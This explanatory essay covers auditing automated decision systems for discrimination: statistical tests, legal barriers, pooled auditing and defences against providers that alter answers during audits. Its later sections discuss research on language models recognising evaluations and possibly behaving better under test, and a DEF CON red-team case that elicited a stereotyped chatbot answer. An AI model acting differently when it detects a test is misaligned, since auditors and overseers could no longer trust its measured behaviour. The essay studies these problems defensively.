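Suppose a tenants' union suspects that a landlord's screening software turns away disabled applicants. If the union has only its members' rejection letters, it doesn't know what information the software had about them or which applicants were accepted, so it has a reason to investigate but no evidence of discrimination. If a court orders the landlord to release two years of decisions with each applicant's disability status, the union can compare rejection rates. If the vendor sells access to the public, the union can submit applications and change one line at a time.

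A company that wants to protect its trade secrets may offer to run the auditor's list of test inputs itself. This is enough for a paired test, but the auditor must trust the company to use the real system and return the real answers. A fixed list also rules out methods that search for discrimination step by step, because they choose each new input based on earlier answers.

An auditor may be unable to control some inputs. A shopping website, for example, might set prices using years of browsing history, which a volunteer can't erase or copy. The auditor can still recruit many people and compare average prices between groups, but can't hold everything else fixed.

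### What ordinary users notice

Users often discover problems before experts do because they see the system at work every day. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes cases in which users of a platform organized themselves to suggest and test explanations for its behaviour. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing.

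In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They posted test images, and other users replied with further evidence, counter-examples and new explanations. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* notes that Twitter later published the code. Twitter's own tests found a small preference for white faces.

In 2019, couples who shared their finances reported that Apple's credit card had given the husband a much higher credit limit than the wife. New York's financial regulator examined the issuing bank's records on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share bank accounts can have different credit histories, and lenders may consider these. The couples were right that the limits differed, but they could not see the credit histories or compare enough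 similar applicants to find out why.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, mention both cases as examples of users uncovering bias, although the regulator's findings don't support the second. To study how people search for bias, they recruited 23 people aged 20 to 64, giving priority to members of marginalised groups. Each participant spent about an hour looking for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. Participants then spent two weeks recording possible bias anywhere online, and some met in groups of three to five to discuss the reports.

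The participants submitted 160 reports, 74 about things they came across in everyday use and 86 from deliberate searches. In the interviews, they usually found the biases the researchers had expected and often found others. The researchers had included a search for weddings because of biases they already knew about, but many participants also pointed out that the pictures lacked disabled people. In the diary study, one participant searched for "person with disability" and got mostly images of people with canes and wheelchairs, which leaves out anyone whose disability isn't visible.

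Professional auditors have paid less attention to such groups. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms and found that they concentrated on the United States, other Western countries and English-language content. Audits that compared groups tended to cover only a few attributes, and often treated race and gender as binary. Users from other countries and groups could help fill these gaps.

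The participants also made mistakes. Some searched for a term because they expected a biased result, and then concluded, with little or no evidence, that they had been right. Similar results led people to opposite conclusions. One or two pictures of people from a minority group sometimes convinced participants that the results were biased and sometimes that they weren't. Only 84 of the 160 reports gave any sign that an algorithm was involved. The rest weren't necessarily errors, because the researchers had asked for uncertain cases and paid $5 per report, up to $30.

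One precaution is to decide beforehand what would count as bias. Someone who suspects that image searches for engineers favour men could plan to count the women in the first 50 pictures and compare their share with women's share of the profession. But not everyone would accept that standard. Some of the participants wanted results that matched the statistics, while others wanted more diverse ones.

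### Tools that turn suspicions into evidence

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that expert audits can only cover the problems that experts think to test for. They built IndieLabel, which lets ordinary users audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. News sites use the program to flag or reject readers' comments, so its errors can silence some groups more than others.

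Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how IndieLabel works. A user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how that user would rate a much larger collection. The user picks a topic, and the tool shows where its predictions differ from Perspective API's scores. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

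Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, and some that experts had not raised. For example, they found that Perspective API flagged too many comments that discussed race or sexual assault, or that used slurs the targeted groups had reclaimed.

They did not always agree with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. More data would not settle that disagreement, so a developer has to decide whose judgement to follow. IndieLabel can also be wrong about its user, because it learns from only about 20 ratings. It lets users read the comments behind an apparent disagreement, which they should do before reporting it.

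In August 2023, hundreds of people tested chatbots for bias and other faults at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Some had no experience of hacking or AI. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, describes how Kelsey Davis, the Black founder of a technology company in Tulsa, tested a chatbot. She first asked about blackface, and the chatbot answered appropriately. She then posed as a white child who wanted to persuade their parents to let them attend a historically Black college. The chatbot suggested telling the parents that the child could run fast and dance well.

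A tester who knew less about racial stereotypes might have stopped after the first question. But a single answer, like the comparison of Jennifer and Jeff, can't show how often the chatbot does this. The organisers also didn't collect demographic data, so the event can't show whether Black participants were better at finding racial bias than other participants.

More recent research has examined how to support such auditors. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, studied both users and AI practitioners, because a user's report helps only if a developer can act on it. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, had non-experts look for gender bias in a program that captions images. They found that the interface design affected which harms people noticed. For instance, a screen that shows captions for men and women side by side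 makes that comparison easy but might distract from differences by age. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, extended this work to people who are subject to AI systems' decisions but may never use the software themselves.

Even with such tools, users still rarely find harms this way because they often lack the computing skills, time and resources, according to AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. AI agents could help with the computing, since they can write a program that submits a thousand pairs of CVs and runs McNemar's test on the answers. Choosing the right comparison is harder. An agent might change only the names, find no difference, and conclude that the software is fair even though it rejects everyone from one postcode. To find out whether agents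 help, researchers could give non-specialists several systems with planted biases and count how many real and false biases they report with and without an agent.

### The Instacart price test

In September 2025, hundreds of volunteers tested whether Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, showed everyone the same prices. Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union organised the work. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Target and Safeway stores. In four of them, the volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. In the fifth, the volunteers were together in one room in Washington, D.C. The results were similar, which suggests that the shoppers'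 locations did not explain the price differences.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%. The volunteers didn't have to know anything about AI, but no shopper could have discovered these differences alone.

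The screenshots also showed that the software must have been assigning shoppers to groups. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups whose members all saw the same price for every item. That would have been almost impossible if the software had drawn each price separately for each shopper, because 15 items with three possible prices each can combine in more than 14 million ways.

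But charging people different prices isn't necessarily discrimination between men and women, or between racial groups. Suppose a store charges some shoppers $3.99 for eggs and others $4.79. It could toss a coin for each shopper, in which case men and women would pay the same on average, or it could charge all men $3.99 and all women $4.79. If half the shoppers are women, two shoppers picked at random will see different prices half the time in either case, so an auditor needs to know who saw which price to tell the two cases apart.

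The organisers had asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income. They compared average prices between groups, then ran regressions that accounted for several characteristics at once. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. Instacart said that it assigned customers to its price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data in the tests, although brands that advertise with it might use behavioural data to set discounts.

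The results are consistent with Instacart's explanation, but they can't rule out a small gap. Only 193 of the 437 participants provided usable data. If, for example, 20 of those 193 were Black and basket totals had a standard deviation of $3, a racial gap of less than about $1.40 per basket would not have been statistically significant.

Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, call the tests controlled experiments. The organisers controlled the store, the time and the groceries, but they could not assign anyone's race or sex, so the comparison between groups was only observational. The volunteers were not representative of the US population, and they had to be comfortable with video calls and screenshots. Giving each volunteer a second account, like the control accounts in the 2014 study of shopping websites, would have helped,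 because race or sex could not have explained frequent price differences between one person's two accounts.

Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year also needs caution. It is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries annually. A family would pay that much more only if it always saw high prices and was compared with a family that always saw low prices. A family that moved between price groups at random would pay close to the average.

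The test still had an effect. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped all its price tests on December 22, 2025, but maintained that it had shown the prices at random.

### Cost and systems that change

The Instacart organisers had to supervise hour-long sessions with hundreds of people and then lost more than half of the submissions, mostly because of missing items, wrong products or incomplete screenshots. Testing a language model takes less effort. An auditor who submits 1,000 CVs under two names, three times each, needs 6,000 queries, which would cost $60 at one cent per query. The experiments with Facebook adverts, by comparison, cost thousands of dollars. Many vendors sell their hiring software only to employers, so an outsider may not be able to buy access.

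Companies also change their systems without telling anyone. Suppose an auditor submits CVs with white names on Monday and the same CVs with Black names on Thursday. If the vendor installs a new version on Wednesday that scores everyone three points lower, the auditor will wrongly attribute the three-point gap to race. Auditors can avoid this mistake by submitting both versions of each CV together, in random order. The Instacart volunteers avoided it by shopping at the same time.

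A result can go out of date even if the test was carefully timed. Nobody can repeat the Instacart test now that the company has ended its price experiments. A vendor can also respond to a critical audit by saying it has since replaced the tested version, and an outsider would have to rerun the whole test to check.

### Terms of service, hacking law and copyright

Consumer Reports lists US laws on hacking, contracts and copyright as barriers to auditing in the public interest, especially for people who can't afford to go to court. Platforms' terms of service often forbid fake accounts, which sock puppet audits need, and automated data collection, which scraping audits need. A company can enforce its terms by closing accounts. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to share the political adverts they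 saw. Facebook said it did this to protect people's privacy.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Auditors feared the law because a prosecutor could argue that breaking a website's terms was such a crime. Mislove and Wilson, who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, joined Christian Sandvig and others in challenging the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not make their research a crime under the Act.

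The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* a year later applied to the whole country. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he had permission to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. But the Court did not decide whether a written rule can make something off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. An auditor who gets around a block is therefore probably at greater risk than one who makes a fake profile on a website open to anyone.

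A company can also sue for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court found that the business hiQ Labs had probably not violated the hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year another judge ruled that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A volunteer probably could not pay for a defence against such a claim, though a university might be able to.

Copyright law creates a separate risk, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. An existing exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but a test for racial bias may not qualify. Supporters of AI research therefore asked for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias. The Librarian of Congress refused it in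 October 2024, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office recognised the importance of the research but concluded that the obstacles supporters described mostly did not come from this law. For example, an exemption would not have stopped companies from suspending auditors' accounts.

Consumer Reports recommends safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith. They would help outsiders with tests they can already run, but would not give them access to records that a company keeps to itself.

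### Data access in the European Union

The EU has given some researchers a right to such records. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, and they don't have to work at a university. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

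Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. It checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because releasing it would seriously threaten security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

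An auditor of job adverts could use this procedure to request information that buying adverts can't provide, such as the platform's predictions of how likely men and women were to click. But a volunteer who isn't affiliated with a research organisation can't apply for non-public data. Article 40 also doesn't cover most of the software that employers and lenders use to make decisions. Workday doesn't run the kind of platform it covers, so a European applicant in Mobley's position couldn't use Article 40 to obtain the company's records.

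## How many queries are needed and whether the answers can be trusted

An auditor has to decide how many queries to send. With too few, a real gap between groups can look like chance, and finding no gap is only weak evidence that there is none. But each query takes money or a volunteer's time, so auditors also want to stop as early as they safely can. Even a huge sample is of little use if the provider gives auditors different answers from the ones it gives its users.

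### Sample size

Suppose an auditor expects a system to select 58% of one group and 53% of another, roughly the gap between white and Black applicants in the pymetrics records. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the two selection rates. The 1.96 is the z-test's threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which means that if a gap of this size exists, the test will detect it four times out of five. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2491) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,545 people per group. For a power of 90%, the auditor replaces 0.84 with 1.28.

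| Selection rates | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 58% and 48% | 390 | 520 |
| 58% and 53% | 1,545 | 2,070 |
| 58% and 56% | 9,600 | 12,860 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,820 | 5,110 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size. Selection rates of 3% and 2% fail the four-fifths rule, but it takes thousands of people per group to tell them apart reliably. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, so a gap of five percentage points in a single position could easily go undetected even if every applicant had stated their race.

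If the groups differ in size, the smaller one limits what the auditor can detect. With 300 people in the smaller group and selection rates near 50%, the auditor can't reliably detect a gap of less than about eight percentage points, however many people are in the larger group.

An auditor who can submit the same input twice needs far fewer queries. For McNemar's test, the sample depends on how often the two versions get different answers:

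Pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × share of pairs that split ÷ gap²

In the earlier example of 1,000 résumés, 6% of pairs split and the gap was two points, so the auditor needs about 1,180 pairs. Comparing two separate groups with selection rates of 50% and 48% would require about 9,800 people in each group. The auditor has to estimate the share of split pairs in advance, usually from a small pilot.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 paired job postings. If the two decisions differ in 6% of pairs, that is enough to detect a gap of less than half a percentage point. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, significant at the 1% level, and the bias reversed in later generations of models.

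More queries reduce only the error due to chance. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, notes that models' answers also shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates. It cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Twenty thousand queries with one prompt give a precise answer only for that prompt, so an auditor will usually learn more by spreading them over several wordings and both orders.

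### Overlapping groups and repeated looks

Testing race and sex together takes more people, because four races and two sexes make eight groups. At 1,545 people per group, the auditor needs 12,360 people instead of the 3,090 needed for two groups. Comparing seven of the groups with the eighth also takes seven tests, and each could produce a false alarm by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by seven, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.69 and the sample to about 2,460 people per group, or nearly 20,000 in total.

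In passive observation, the auditor can't choose how many people from each group to include. If Black women make up 6% of applicants, the auditor needs records on about 25,750 applicants to get 1,545 Black women.

Some audits of language models found a penalty for Black men but not for Black women. To confirm such a pattern, an auditor has to compare the racial gap among men with the racial gap among women, and both gaps contain chance error. Detecting a five-point difference between the two gaps takes about 3,090 people in each of four groups, or about 12,360 in total, which is four times as many as detecting a single five-point gap takes.

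Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a system treats two groups alike, and an auditor runs a z-test after every 300 people, planning to stop at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one test, about 14% with five, and about 19% with ten. An auditor who uses the ordinary formula therefore has to fix the sample size at the start and test once at the end.

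### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Sequential tests let the auditor check the results after every query. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends them for urgent audits, such as those of healthcare models, and bases its own test on the mathematics of betting.

A simplified version works with paired résumés. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each pair, bets a quarter of the current total that the white name will do better. The total grows by a quarter if the white name does better, shrinks by a quarter if the Black name does, and stays the same if both get the same answer. If names make no difference, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore stop and report bias as soon as the total reaches $20. In the earlier example, where 40 pairs favoured the white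 name and 20 the Black name, the total would have been about $24 after the last pair. This bet detects only bias against Black names. To test for bias in either direction, the auditor would split the starting dollar between two opposite bets and would need more pairs.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test for a slightly different question, which is whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that a regulator has set, such as five points. The auditor draws people at random from a pool, sends them to the system one at a time, and after each answer calculates:

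Λ = log(likelihood of the answers under the best-fitting gap above the tolerance ÷ their likelihood under the best-fitting gap within it)

If Λ reaches 2.77, the answers are 16 times as likely under a violation as under compliance, and the auditor reports a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the answers are nearly five times as likely under compliance, and the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor sends another query. If Λ has reached neither limit after 4,000 queries or by the time the pool runs out, the result is inconclusive.

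Suppose a system selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and the tolerance is five percentage points. After 200 people from each group, Λ is about 2.0, so the auditor continues. If the rates stay the same, Λ is about 3.0 after 300 people from each group, and the auditor has already stopped and reported a violation by then.

The researchers tried this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, comparing men and women in two public datasets, ACS and Adult. They ran each audit 20 times. The table gives the results for one model per dataset, with a tolerance of five points. The true positive rate is the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model correctly identifies.

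| What the auditor compared | True gap | Average queries | Correct result, sequential test | Correct result, full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Selection rates, ACS | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| True positive rates, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| True positive rates, ACS | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

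The sequential test needs far fewer queries than the full sample when the gap is far above the tolerance, but only slightly fewer when the gap is close to it. In all four rows, when the sequential test failed, its result was inconclusive, not wrong. The comparison with the full sample is a little unfair in the third row, because the full sample was the entire pool of 3,362 people from which the researchers had calculated the true gap, so it could not have given a wrong answer.

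Some systems return a score as well as a decision. When the auditor could see the models' raw scores, the average number of queries needed to test selection rates in ACS fell from 2,349 to 708. Raw scores did not consistently reduce the number needed for true positive rates. This version of the test also checks for a gap in scores, which is not the same as a gap in decisions.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't promise an exact error rate. Their limits come from a classic test for choosing between two specific values, whereas here both violation and compliance cover a range of possible gaps. The betting test has a guaranteed false alarm rate. An auditor whose result may end up in court would probably want that guarantee, even if it required more queries.

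### Choosing each query

A sequential test still takes people in random order, but an auditor can sometimes reduce the number of queries further by using the answers so far to choose the next one. Yan and Zhang proposed such a method for fairness audits in 2022. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu explain in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) that it assumes the auditor has a finite list of possible models that includes the real one. The auditor queries inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and each answer rules some of them out. Once the auditor has reconstructed the model, they can calculate the gap between groups.

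Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and that the cut-off is one of 100 possible values. Each query about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of the remaining values, so seven queries are enough to find the cut-off. The auditor can then work out each group's approval rate from public income data, without more queries.

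This works only if the assumption is true. If the lender has a higher cut-off in some postcodes, the seven answers will lead to a precise but wrong result. Even a nearly correct copy can mislead. Ajarra and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated gap is at most the share of people whose decisions the copy gets wrong, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. That limit is loose when one group is small. If the copy is wrong about 2% of people and the smaller group is 10% of the population, the gap could be off by as much as 20 percentage points.

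One method treats the model's output as a sum of contributions from single inputs and combinations of inputs, and estimates only the large contributions. The auditor then doesn't need to reconstruct the whole model or have a list of candidate models. But halving the margin of error on a measured gap between groups still takes roughly four times as many queries.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the idea to language models, which have far too many possible versions to list. They audited systems that score text, such as a filter that rates how toxic a comment is. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They wanted to know how much the AUC differs between comments about different groups. The method works as follows:

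1. The auditor queries a small starting set that covers both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models that must both come close to the answers so far. One aims for the largest gap that those answers allow, and the other for the smallest.
3. If the two gaps are close enough together, the auditor stops and reports their midpoint.
4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the inputs on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and goes back to step 2.

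| System | Margin of error in the gap | Queries, adaptive | Queries, random within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comment filter with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, about 41-fold, was for a filter that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the reduction was about fivefold at the tighter margin and much smaller at the wider one. That model's gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so a margin of 0.05 is too wide to show which group the model serves better.

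These counts are also somewhat optimistic. They record when the average error fell below the margin, which the researchers could check because they knew the true gap. A real auditor sees only the distance between the two stand-ins and might need more queries. The method requires a large pool of inputs, about 50,000 in these tests, and the auditor must already know the right answer and the group for each one.

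### Pooling results between auditors

Some auditors can send enough queries but lack realistic inputs. Job applications and patient records are confidential, and any one employer or hospital holds them for only part of the population. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors combine their results without showing each other the inputs. Each auditor queries the same system and shares only four numbers: how many queries it sent for each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable decision. The auditors then add up these counts.

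| | Group A, favourable | Group B, favourable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 50 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| Auditor 2 | 2 of 4 | 46 of 100 | 4 points |
| Counts added together | 52 of 104 | 47 of 104 | 4.8 points |

In this invented example, averaging the two gaps would give 14.5 points, because four people would count as much as 100. Adding the counts gives the same answer that one auditor would get from all 208 queries. Biswas and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 simulated auditors testing how a language model classifies comments. When the auditors held similar data, 90% of their separate estimates fell within a range of 14 points, but that range grew to 181 points out of a possible 200 when their data differed greatly, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

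As with a vendor's records, the auditors should add up the counts separately for each job.

Because the inputs stay private, no auditor can check another's counts, and someone working for the provider could join and send false counts. In one simulation, the model's true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was 23 points, but two dishonest participants among 22 brought the estimate into the range that counted as fair.

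Discarding unusual reports would not solve this, because it would also exclude honest auditors with unusual data. Biswas and colleagues instead have the auditors report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and compare each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same set of inputs each time, so its proportions stay fairly steady. A dishonest auditor that keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the others' results will be less consistent, so the honest auditors give its reports less weight.

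In experiments, the defence reduced the average error by up to 78% compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, a very or moderately unfair model never passed as fair. Verdicts on nearly fair models were harder to protect, since a small error can change them. The design assumes that somebody vets the auditors before they join, that the dishonest ones don't coordinate, and that the provider can't tell an auditor's query from a customer's.

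### Whether auditors get the answers that users get

That last assumption matters for every method of saving queries, and a provider may have reason to break it. On December 31, 2025, Reuters reported on how Meta responded to Japanese regulators worried about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram (also carried by Carrier Management, 2025). The regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms, to see how well the company dealt with scams.

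According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam adverts in the library, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. One memo reported finding fewer than 100 such adverts in the last week and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the identity checks on all advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta then used the tactic in other countries. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), another copy of the Reuters story, quotes a document describing lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

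Meta says this was not misleading, because staff removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a partial defence, since users did see fewer scams. But the searches no longer measured how common scams were. If 500 of 10,000 scam adverts contain the words regulators search for, deleting those 500 reduces the regulators' count to zero while 95% of the scams remain.

In December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts, as Smalley reported in *European Commission* (2026). That view focuses on how Meta assessed and limited the risk, not on the library searches.

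The Meta case concerned fraud, but a provider can also adjust its answers to a discrimination test if it recognises the queries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few altered answers could change an audit's result:

Minimum number of altered answers = (true gap − tolerance) × number of people in the smaller group

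With 200 people in each group, hiding a gap ten points over the tolerance requires altering at least 20 of the 400 answers, while hiding a gap one point over requires altering only two.

### Check queries

One defence is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. The auditor can learn them by sending the same inputs through the public service as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters the answer to any of these check queries, the auditor will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching the provider as:

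Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the test, m the number of altered answers, k the number of check queries, and q the chance that the provider can't tell a check query from any other query.

| Altered answers out of 400 | 50 check queries, q = 1 | 50 check queries, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 22% | 12% |

Check queries therefore work well when the provider has a large gap to hide, but poorly when the gap is only just over the tolerance. The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because it allows for checking the same query twice. By an exact count, the auditor would still need to know the true answers to about 270 of the 400 queries to have a 90% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers, even if every check query is different and the provider can't recognise any of them.

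Answers can also fail to match for innocent reasons. If an honest system changes its answer at random 2% of the time, at least one of 50 check queries will fail to match in about 64% of audits (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The auditor therefore needs to repeat queries and send the ones being compared at the same time, as in a paired test, and should treat mismatches as evidence only if there are more than chance would produce.

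### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for regulators that makes small alterations much less useful. The regulator and the provider first agree on a list of queries far longer than the test needs, and the provider has to answer all of them. The provider then sends the regulator a digest, a short code calculated from all its answers, so it can't change any of them later without being caught.

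Next, the regulator retrieves the answers it wants using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The regulator encrypts its request, and the provider's computer combines the encrypted request with the entire list of answers without decrypting the request. The regulator then decrypts the result to get the answer it asked for, and the provider does not learn which one it was.

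For example, suppose the tolerance is ten points and the true gap is 11. In an ordinary test with 200 people in each group, a provider that knows the 400 queries could pass by altering two answers. If the regulator instead picks its 400 queries at random from a list of 4,000, the gap among those 400 will typically differ from the gap in the full list by about five points in either direction, and the provider can't know which. To be 95% sure of passing, the provider would have to reduce the gap in the full list to about two points, which takes roughly 176 altered answers, or 4.4% of the list. With 50 check queries, the regulator would have about a 90% chance of detecting the alterations, compared with 22% in the ordinary test.

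The protocol still depends on check queries, because encryption can show that the provider didn't change its answers after committing to them, but not that the answers came from the system its customers use. The protocol also requires the provider's cooperation, which a regulator may be able to demand but a journalist or campaign group usually can't. Their best protection is to send realistic queries through the service customers use.

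### Whether language models recognise discrimination tests

Even if a provider is honest, a language model might recognise a test and respond differently than it would in real use. Most of the research on this concerns tests of safety and capability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones.

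We can learn little about discrimination tests from these figures. Only 21 of the 413 test transcripts came from sets about discrimination or social bias, and the overall scores combine them with tests of hacking skills, graduate-level science and much else. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may not notice a test unprompted, and noticing one doesn't necessarily change its answer.

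Studies of bias provide some indirect evidence. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) gave language models descriptions of different kinds of people and compared the models' behaviour on several tasks. On standard exam questions, the differences between groups were negligible and mostly random. The models showed more bias when grading a user's answers, and pronounced bias when giving advice on salary negotiations. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that gaps appeared in hiring decisions once they added realistic details about the employer.

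Both results would be expected if models behave better when they detect a test, but neither study measured whether the models had detected one. A simpler explanation is that an exam question has a correct answer, which leaves little room for a person's sex or race to affect the response, whereas a salary recommendation is a judgement. Details about an employer can also change the model's estimate of what the employer wants.

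A more direct experiment would send the same pairs of résumés in two formats, one that looks like a test and one copied from an employer's real system, with the same job and instructions. The researchers would ask the model, in a separate conversation, which format looks like a test. A smaller gap between groups in the format it picks would be fairly good evidence that recognizing a test affects the model's answers. Because the experiment compares two gaps, it would need about four times as many queries to detect a difference between them as an ordinary paired test needs to detect a single gap of the same size.

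## What access to the inside of the system adds

If a provider can alter its system's answers during a test, an auditor might want to see more than the answers. Casper and colleagues argue for such access and list five weaknesses of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in a blog post, *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She calls all five points wrong, but she accepts three as facts and denies only that they matter.

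### Five objections and a reply

The first objection, from Casper and colleagues, is that a system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures. O'Neil answers that she avoids guessing by using all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. For disparate impact this is better evidence than invented inputs, because the claim is about real groups. But O'Neil gets her data from companies that cooperate or regulators that insist, and many outsiders have neither. Mobley's lawyers asked for similar records and mostly failed to get them. There is also no historical data for a system that nobody has used yet.

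Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil, who recommends a battery of tests, doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes. She is right that an association inside a model harms nobody if it never affects a decision. But the tests can miss discrimination in cases that nobody thought to include. A lender that refuses one postcode passes every test that changes only the applicant's name, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompts included ordinary details about the employer.

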